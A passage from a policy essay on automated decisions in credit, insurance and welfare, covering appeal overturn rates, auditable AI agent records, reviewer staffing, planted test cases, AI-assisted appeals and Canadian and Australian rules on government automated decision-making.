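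However, patients and services differ between Medicaid managed care and Medicare Advantage, and rules differ between states. Newer figures show that automatic outside review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high overturn rate. In 2025 UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic outside review. Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% in Medicare Advantage, where every refusal an insurer upholds goes to an outside reviewer. Insurers reversed 95% of appealed nursing facility refusals and 36% of those for long-term care hospitals, although the same Medicare rule covers both.

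KFF suggests that an insurer might also give way to protect its star rating, the score Medicare publishes for each plan, because a refusal reversed by the independent reviewer counts against it. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to approve the ones it gets. This could also explain the nursing facility figures. A stay there costs Medicare about $16,000 on average, against $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, so the insurer has less to gain by upholding a refusal. It is equally possible that insurers were right more often when they refused long-term care hospital stays.

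In the model, careful checking raises *s* and giving way to avoid trouble raises *f*. With *w* still at 0.6, an insurer that catches 95% of wrong refusals and also reverses 60% of the right ones has an overturn rate of 81%, almost exactly the rate for Medicare Advantage in 2024. Patients gain from both changes, but an analyst who counted every reversal as a corrected mistake would overestimate the number of wrong refusals. Even the lower bound of 9.3% would then be too high.

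### The figures that bodies would need to publish

KFF reports that a rule proposed in 2026 would require American insurers to publish the counts behind their percentages, the number of refusals upheld on appeal, and standard definitions of the denominators. It wouldn't require a breakdown by type of service. For Medicare Advantage, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that CMS collect data on each request, including the service and the contractor that handled it. CMS is running a voluntary pilot and intends to make more detailed reporting compulsory from 2027, but the results are several years away. A bill in Congress would make insurers report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI.

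To show whether people can correct wrong decisions, an organisation would need to publish:

1. the number of adverse decisions of each type, and whether software, an employee or both settled them;
2. the number of people who appealed, and the number who sent a new request, withdrew or settled;
3. the number of reversals at each stage, in full and in part, with the main reason for each;
4. the reviewers' results on test cases with known answers, which give *s* and *f*, with the number of reviewers and the time they spend on a case;
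5. the share of unappealed decisions that independent experts find wrong in a random sample.

Few organisations publish the test results or the random sample, though these figures would settle most of the arguments. Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can calculate *w* by subtracting *f* from the overturn rate and dividing the result by *s* − *f*. For the organisation with new reviewers, *w* is (0.26 − 0.05) ÷ (0.4 − 0.05), or 0.6, so the public would learn that its decisions had not improved.

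If experts check a random sample of 400 unappealed decisions, their estimate of the error rate will usually be within five percentage points of the truth. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, this would have narrowed the range of possible error rates from almost 89 points to about nine. At an hour per file and $200 an hour, the check would cost only $80,000. Michigan learned how often its fraud program was wrong only when it reviewed the program's findings, years after the damage. Only 13 of the 37 states in the inspector general's 2023 report regularly checked a sample of their Medicaid insurers' refusals, and CMS did not say whether it agreed that all of them should have to.

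The sample hardly needs to grow with the number of decisions. Four hundred files would be enough for both Medicare Advantage's millions of refusals and the 20,000 that two WISeR contractors issued in their first three months.

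## Designs that keep review effective

A lender can learn from a random sample of 400 files that its reviewers miss most mistakes, but it still has to fix the problem. Rehiring everyone who left is the simplest solution and the one a lender is least likely to choose. There are cheaper measures, and Ana's refusal is a fair test of them because her appeals officer could have approved the loan but didn't.

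### A decision record that someone can replay

To replay a decision, a reviewer gives the same inputs to the same version of the software and checks whether the result is the same. This is easy with a scoring model, and Ana's officer got 0.17 again. It is much harder with an agent, because a language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs on one file can follow different steps and end in different decisions.

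Besides a score and a version number, an agent's record therefore needs the instructions the agent received (its prompt), every lookup it made (its tool calls) with the results, and the text of the rules it applied. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a log can show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the result. In a benefits case, the log might read "checked earnings" without showing whose earnings the agent found. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would also store the policy clause behind each decision, so a reviewer can trace a contested decision to a rule. This would have been useful in Colorado, where no clause supported the asset limit that kept cancer patients off Medicaid.

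*Brain API* (2026) describes a small test comparing a full decision record with an ordinary log. It poses six questions that an auditor might ask after the event and tries to answer them from each record alone. All six could be answered from the full record, but only two from the ordinary log. An auditor using the ordinary log could not tell which alternatives the system had considered or whether anyone could reproduce the choice. The full record's perfect score is unsurprising because its designers also wrote the questions, but the gaps in the ordinary log are real.

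#### When a replay gives a different answer

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of AI models on two invented office tasks, triaging money-laundering alerts and dealing with faulty data. On the data task, one agent reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases but took the same steps in the same order for only 26%. For a trade with a negative price, all three runs quarantined the record, but only the first called the tool that alerts a person. Another model repeated its steps exactly but still changed its decision in a few cases. These models are old by now, so the percentages will have changed, but a reviewer who compares only the final answers can still miss that the agent consulted different evidence each time.

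Rerunning an agent once is a weak test of whether its decision is stable. Suppose an agent refuses a certain file 90% of the time and approves it 10% of the time. Two runs will give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), three runs 73% and eight runs only 43%. An officer who reruns the agent once will usually get the same answer and may conclude that the system is stable. Eight runs are more likely to show that the refusal was partly bad luck, which is a good reason to have a person look at the file.

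A decision can't be replayed once the model that made it is gone. Suppliers update the models they host without notice, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), and a reviewer who reruns a case and gets a different answer can't tell whether the cause is chance, a new version or a changed input. If the new model approves an applicant whom the old one refused, this doesn't show that the old one was wrong. An organisation can insist on a copy of every version, but the supplier of a large hosted model is unlikely to agree. So the record has to be good enough for someone to judge the decision without rerunning the model. A reviewer mainly needs to know whether the facts and the rules support the refusal, and getting the same answer again is weak evidence of that.

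Asking the model afterwards why it refused someone doesn't make up for a missing record of its reasons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to agents that write software, treats a reason invented later as quite different from one recorded at the time. Records can also look complete but be wrong. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the program that ran the tests entered a standard label, such as "investigate", whenever it couldn't read the agent's decision, and the logs don't distinguish these entries from real decisions. For cases with changing decisions, it also rewrote the logs and left the tool results blank. If a benefits office kept records this way, it would lose evidence in the cases most likely to be appealed.

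Storage costs very little. If each record takes two megabytes, a lender making 100,000 decisions a month adds 200 gigabytes a month. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping seven years of records costs about $340 a month. Privacy is a stronger objection, because the records hold payslips, bank statements and medical notes that thieves could use. Restricting access reduces the risk, as does deleting records as soon as the time for an appeal has passed, but some faults come to light years later.

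A full record alone would not have made Ana's challenge succeed, since her officer had no reason to doubt what was in it. It would have helped later by letting an ombudsman see which entry raised the score and what address the card company had for the cardholder.

### A reserve of reviewers

A lender can work out how many reviewers it needs. Suppose it decides 100,000 applications a month and refuses 10% of them. If 11.5% of the refused applicants appeal, the same rate as in Medicare Advantage in 2024, it receives 1,150 appeals. If each appeal takes three hours, a reviewer with 120 hours a month for casework can handle 40 appeals, so the lender needs 29 reviewers.

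The result depends heavily on the share who appeal.

| Share of refused applicants who appeal | Appeals a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 1,150 | 29 |
| 23% | 2,300 | 58 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 125 |

Even at 11.5%, a team of 29 has only 30 hours to spare each month. If appeals rise 10% in a busy month, the team falls 315 hours short and leaves 105 people waiting. Clearing that backlog would take more than ten normal months, unless a quiet month follows. A team of 35 could handle 1,400 appeals a month and would be busy for about 82% of its time in a normal month.

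If a reviewer costs $120,000 a year including overheads, 35 reviewers cost $4.2 million. This is $3.50 for each application the lender decides, which it could cover with a slightly higher interest rate. It is also about $300 for each appeal, more than the $180 the lender expects to earn from a borrower like Ana, so a lender that weighs the cost of each appeal separately will always have a reason to cut the team.

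The reserve therefore has to be protected. A regulator could tie its budget to the number of refusals and forbid managers to lend its members to other departments, as the IRS lent its IT and human resources staff. A stricter rule would limit automated refusals to the number whose appeals the reviewers can handle. With 29 reviewers, the lender can take 1,160 appeals a month. If 23% of refused applicants appeal, that covers about 5,000 automated refusals, and a person would have to decide the other 5,000 cases. An organisation that refused people carelessly would get more appeals and have to hire reviewers or refuse fewer people. It could also make appealing harder, so the regulator would have to watch for a sudden fall in appeals.

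The most serious objection to a staffing quota is that headcount doesn't measure knowledge. The lender could meet its quota with 29 new employees who only rerun the model. A reserve big enough for a busy month also has little to do in a quiet one, which makes it easy to cut at the next budget meeting. Both problems are smaller if the reviewers have useful work between appeals.

Three hours would have been plenty for Ana's case. A phone call about her old addresses takes ten minutes, as long as one of the 29 knows why credit files get mixed and has told the others.

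### Blind cases and planted errors

The spare time could go to cases that reviewers decide without seeing the software's score. Each month the lender's software would pick 500 applications at random and send the documents to reviewers with the score hidden. A reviewer would see the score only after deciding and writing down her reasons. If her decision didn't match the score, a senior colleague would look at the file. At an hour each, the 500 cases would occupy about four reviewers for a month, which a team of 35 can spare when its workload is normal.

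The reviewers get regular practice on ordinary applications, including the easy ones that new staff used to learn from. Because they decide before seeing the machine's number, it can't lead them to abandon a correct judgement, as happened to some of the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment. The lender can also compare their judgements with the machine's on a set of cases that doesn't depend on who chooses to appeal.

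But reviewers learn little from practice without feedback, and a lender never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. It can find out by lending to some of them. The software will have refused about 50 of the 500 applications. Suppose the reviewers would have approved 20 of these, and the lender makes all 20 loans. If three borrowers default, it loses $8,100 on them and earns $5,100 on the other 17, a net cost of $3,000. That is a small cost for evidence about whether its reviewers can identify good borrowers the software refuses.

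A lender can measure how well reviewers handle appeals by planting files in their queue for which it already knows the right answer. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and tells the screener afterwards whether she spotted it. The ICO suggests a similar method, mystery shopping. The best test files for appeals are old cases that ended in a reversal, with the names changed.

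Reviewing forty planted errors at three hours each takes one reviewer a month. If the team catches 28, its catch rate is 70%, give or take about 14 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches 90% from one that catches 40%, but not 70% from 80%. If the lender also plants correct refusals, it can measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them. It needs both rates to interpret its overturn rate.

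Planted files contain only the faults that somebody has already thought of. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and managers may use the results to punish individuals, which would encourage reviewers to play safe. Checking planted files also takes time away from real appeals. Carney raises a more basic objection to internal checks in general, including random audits. He thinks it takes "heroic optimism" to expect them to make a department correct itself, and Robodebt supports his view, since officials there already knew what was wrong. The results need to go to a regulator or the public as well as to managers, who might not want them.

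This design could have saved Ana if the planted cases had included a mixed file. The officer would have missed it, learned why the address mattered, and checked the next one. But someone has to add that file to the set. It could come from an earlier victim who won her appeal, or the lender could have asked its analyst to build thirty test cases from memory before she left. That would have taken her a week or two and would probably have preserved more of her knowledge than a manual, because reviewers would have to apply it to each case.

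### Reversing decisions that nobody can justify

Under a default rule, an organisation that can't reconstruct and justify a contested decision has to reverse it. Parts of the law already work this way, including the American rule on credit entries that nobody can verify and the Australian rule that Centrelink had to prove a debt. Stewart's presumption against organisations that haven't kept the relevant version of a model is a milder form of this rule.

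The effect of a reversal would depend on the decision. A welfare office would resume the payments, and an insurer would pay the claim. A lender would have to have a person decide the application again without the disputed item, but could still refuse the loan. A bank that closes an account because it suspects crime would have to convince an ombudsman in private that the closure was justified.

The rule will benefit some people who don't deserve it. Whether this is acceptable depends on *w*, here the share of unexplained decisions that are wrong. Reversing them all harms the organisation in a share 1 − *w* of cases, and upholding them all harms the applicants in a share *w*. If wrongly losing a benefit does three times as much harm as wrongly paying one, reversal is the better default when 3*w* > 1 − *w*, that is, when *w* is above one quarter.

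A default rule that cancels any decision the agency can't explain would have cancelled about 34,000 false fraud findings and about 6,000 true ones among those Michigan's program made on its own. The agency could have reopened the 6,000 by having an examiner call the employers. At an agency whose unexplained decisions are nearly always right, the same rule would mostly waste money, but the agency could reduce the cost by keeping better records so that it can explain more of its decisions.

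A stronger objection is that the rule rewards plausible writing. An organisation facing an automatic reversal will produce a justification, and a language model can write a fluent one for either outcome in seconds. The rule therefore has to require material from the time of the decision. An outside reviewer should be able to check when the organisation created it, which is why *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes sealing each record so that anyone can detect later changes.

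Ana's outcome depends on what the lender has to justify. If it only has to justify its calculation, she loses again, because it has the file, the model and the score and can reconstruct the calculation perfectly. If it also has to justify any fact she disputes, it needs evidence that the card is hers, such as a matching date of birth or Social Security number. It has none, so a person decides again without the default, the model puts her risk at 0.04, and she gets the van. Applicants who did default would dispute their entries too, but the lender could confirm most of those matches in minutes.

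### Correcting everyone the same fault affected

Each of these designs helps only people who complain, and most people don't. Carney has calculated that only one in every 2,000 robodebts reached the tribunal for external review, which is roughly 400 of the 794,000. Tribunal members found the method unlawful in about 210 cases, and the government appealed none of them.

The low number of appeals would matter much less if one successful appeal led the organisation to look for everyone in the same position. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 115 of them appeal and 92 win. If the organisation corrects only those 92 cases, 908 people stay wrongly refused, but if it searches for similar cases after the first win, it can correct all 1,000.

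The search needs records that show which rule or model version decided each case. Australia's departments had not labelled the robodebts, so to count how many had reached the tribunal, staff had to search debt files by hand for runs of identical fortnightly earnings, which real workers on benefits rarely have. Nobody could do this for the internal reviews, so no one knows how many people asked Centrelink to reconsider a robodebt and lost.

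#### Australia's new referral power

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the tribunal that had handled the robodebt cases, and it has powers designed to prevent a repetition. It can publish important social security rulings with names removed. Its president can send a case that raises a wider issue to a senior panel, whose ruling most members must then take into account. The president must also report systemic problems to ministers, departments and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. A department has three months to tell the council what it has done about a problem referred to it.

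The first referral concerned a computer error in how Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, had assigned earnings to benefit fortnights when a pay period overlapped two of them. At least 100,000 payments were wrong. The tribunal quickly referred the problem, in December 2024, but in March 2025 the council declined to hold an inquiry. The department had already paused debt recovery after the ruling that exposed the problem, and Parliament later dealt with the errors through a retrospective law and a compensation scheme that Carney considers arbitrary.

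A second problem never came to light through the tribunal. In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a jobseeker's payments for breaking the rules, but the software went on cancelling them automatically. The department took ten months to pause the cancellations after it recognised the mistake.

Carney concludes that the new powers are necessary but far from sufficient. They still depend on somebody appealing, and the department then has three months to answer, during which a program that opens 20,000 cases a week could open another 260,000. The answer need not include a correction. He wants a regulator that can monitor automated decisions without waiting for complaints and enforce its findings. He also wants the public to have full access to the algorithms used in welfare, and would have the government build its own software if suppliers refuse.

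The main objection to a general correction is cost. British courts found a similar fault in how Universal Credit treats people whose paydays shift, and the government refused to change the system for everyone because rebuilding it would be too expensive. Some people would also lose from a general correction. The Australian earnings error had produced underpayments as well as overpayments, so a department that reopens every file may find people who owe it money. A fair scheme could pay those who are owed and write off the rest, but ministers would have to fund it. Someone also has to judge whether a decision was reversed because of a faulty rule or only a missing document, as in Helen's case.

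If an earlier applicant with a mixed file had won a challenge, and the lender had then checked its other files for accounts at unfamiliar addresses and kept checking, it would have caught Ana's before giving her a decision and might have spared her the refusal. Such a search is the only design here that could have helped her without a challenge on her part. A search prompted by her own successful challenge would come too late for her van.

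### AI that writes appeals and AI that decides them

Insurers use AI to refuse care, and Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, advises patients to use it to respond. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026), published in a newsletter for patients, gives an example. If a California regulator has overturned an insurer's demand for an X-ray before an MRI scan, an AI model can reuse the regulator's wording in a later patient's appeal.

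Lowering the cost of an appeal makes smaller refusals worth contesting. If a tool cuts that cost from $250 to $50, and good claims still succeed 40% of the time, the smallest refusal worth appealing falls from $625 to $125. People who write badly, speak another language or are too ill to spend an evening on a letter benefit most from such a tool.

The most valuable tools help people get evidence. The news organisation ProPublica offers a free one, *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*, which writes a request for the claim file. This file contains the notes and documents the insurer used. Most Americans with a denial have a right to it, and the insurer should send it within 30 days. Some patients have had a denial reversed after phone recordings in their files showed that the insurer's staff had caused the error. This fits Stewart's findings on access to evidence.

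Better tools could overwhelm the reviewers, however. In a survey that Unell cites, 21% of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance said that they or a relative had been refused coverage in the past year, and about half of those refused had appealed. People may remember the refusals they fought and forget the rest, which would help explain why the appeal rates that insurers report are so much lower. If half of all refused applicants did appeal, the lender with 29 reviewers would need 125. Fluent letters also make weak cases look strong, and a tool may invent a fact that the applicant doesn't notice. An organisation short of reviewers will then want AI to read the appeals.

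#### AI as the first reviewer

Letting an AI decide appeals can work well if it can grant them but not reject them. It reads the whole file, asks the applicant for anything missing and grants the clear cases, and a person decides the rest. Suppose it grants 500 of the lender's 1,150 appeals. Reviewing the other 650 takes 1,950 hours, so the lender needs 17 reviewers instead of 29, or it can keep all 29 and have them spend over five hours on each difficult case. If the AI grants an appeal by mistake, the organisation loses money but the applicant is no worse off, as with the VA's death-benefit program.

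People will learn which wording gets the AI to grant an appeal, and their own AI tools will learn faster. A lender can limit the damage by having reviewers check a sample of the appeals the AI grants. It also has to make sure that reviewers don't take an unexplained "not granted" on the rest as advice to refuse.

#### AI as the final reviewer

Letting AI make the final decision to reject an appeal is much more controversial. One argument for it is that many people waiting for a tribunal would prefer a decision today. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the newest models also followed the law more reliably than judges did. AI reviewers don't get tired, and they cost so little that an organisation could examine every refusal without waiting for a complaint.

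One argument against using AI to review automated decisions is that both systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose software wrongly refuses 10% of applicants, and an AI reviewer that examines every refusal misses 10% of the errors. If the two systems make unrelated mistakes, only 1% of applicants end up wrongly refused. If the reviewer is the same model reading the same file, it will miss most of the errors and the figure will be closer to 10%. A second model from a different supplier can help catch reasoning errors but not errors in the data. In Ana's case, both models would read about the other woman's default.

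AI reviewers can also be inconsistent. In Khatchadourian's money-laundering task, agents gave the same decision every time in 68% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The outcome of an appeal shouldn't depend on which run of the reviewer decides it. Unlike with a human judge, an organisation can run an AI reviewer several times on the same case, and it could send every split result to a person.

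In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the law professor Abiri (2026) argues that people accept authority when they can question it, put their side to someone impartial and get an answer they understand, and that a system can perform well without earning that acceptance. He asks for a "credible second look", with published deadlines and a remedy that corrects the rule as well as the individual result. An AI reviewer might meet some of these conditions, because it can listen for as long as the applicant wants to talk and explain itself in her language. But the organisation that refused her also chose the AI and wrote its instructions, and she can't see whether those tell it to be strict.

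The objection is much weaker if a tribunal runs the AI and a person can hear the case afterwards. France's ban on deciding administrative appeals by algorithm alone seems right as long as claimants have no way to challenge a mistaken final decision.

Ana might do best with an assistant of her own. It could check whether the credit bureau had mixed up her file by asking her where she has lived and comparing her answers with the bureau's report. The lender's analyst used to make this check, but the lender can't cut Ana's assistant. The assistant could then write to the bureau and the lender and attach the proof. Someone at the lender would still need the authority to act on the letter.

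### What Canada and Australia require of government

Both countries have rules that put parts of these designs into practice for their federal governments.

Canada's rules apply to systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, tool or statistical model that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes partial automation, even if an officer makes the final decision.

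The 2023 version of the directive, whose provisions the government has since renumbered, addresses the problem of retired models. When a department uses proprietary software, the supplier must deliver every released version, and the department must keep them all. The government must also have the right to test the software for an investigation or a court case, and to bring in outsiders to examine it. Employees must have enough training in how the system works to review and explain it, except at the lowest of four impact levels, where the directive requires no training. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

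A department determines its level by completing a questionnaire, which it must publish. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80% on safeguards, which include audit trails and a way to appeal, may deduct 15% from its risk score.

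The deduction can remove the requirement that a person make the decision. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III, where a person must decide. Good answers about safeguards reduce the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, where software may decide alone. This is defensible if the safeguards work, but the department is grading its own plans. The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, which lowers the total when the question is about risk. A department that has lost the people who understood its system could therefore end up with a lower impact level than one that kept them.

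Evaluations of the Canadian scheme have found it patchy. Early in the scheme, The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported that only two tools had gone through the formal assessment. The government's third review, summarised in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck*, found gaps and "blind spots" that limited the directive's effectiveness. By 2024 more departments had published assessments, but nearly half of the assessments came from the immigration department, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. People interviewed for that study said the assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists worked on them with the IT staff.

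A department also decides for itself whether its software assists in decisions. If it calls a program a display tool, as the government did with Chinook in *Mehrara*, it can argue that the program does not. The duty to keep old versions of software would not have preserved the officers' spreadsheets in that case.

Australia's scheme is newer and looser. Since December 2025, government policy has required agencies to assess the risks of their uses of AI. Under guidance from the Digital Transformation Agency, when AI materially influences a decision that has a legal or significant effect on someone, an agency should tell her that AI played a part and how to challenge the decision. The use of AI shouldn't reduce her rights of review, and the agency should make sure that somebody on its staff can answer questions about the decision in a court or tribunal.

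This last point addresses the loss of experts, which the Canadian directive covers only through training. An agency that dismissed everyone who understood its system would plainly be ignoring the guidance. But a single employee who understands the system is enough to satisfy it, and that employee may resign. She may also have the knowledge and time to appear before a tribunal a few times a year, but no time to help people whose cases never reach one.

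The Australian guidance concerns AI, so it could miss a scheme similar to Robodebt, whose averaging few people would call artificial intelligence. The Canadian directive avoids this gap because its definition expressly includes systems based on fixed rules. The Australian government is working on separate legislation for automated decisions and renewed its commitment to legislate in July 2026. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use programs to make significant decisions, but Carney doubts they will have to explain how the programs work.

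Carney also reports that researchers found patchy compliance with Australian agencies' existing duty to publish statements about their use of AI. He would object to Canada's impact levels as well. The error in assigning earnings involved small sums each fortnight, which an assessor might have rated as low risk, but it led to at least 100,000 wrong payments. Abiri worries that under such schemes an organisation can publish policies and assessments that change nothing, and that people who notice this trust it less than before.

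Neither scheme would cover Ana's lender, because both bind only government. Canada's proposed general AI law lapsed before the 2025 election. The privacy bill that followed in June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, but it would impose some duties on businesses that use automated decision systems, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026).
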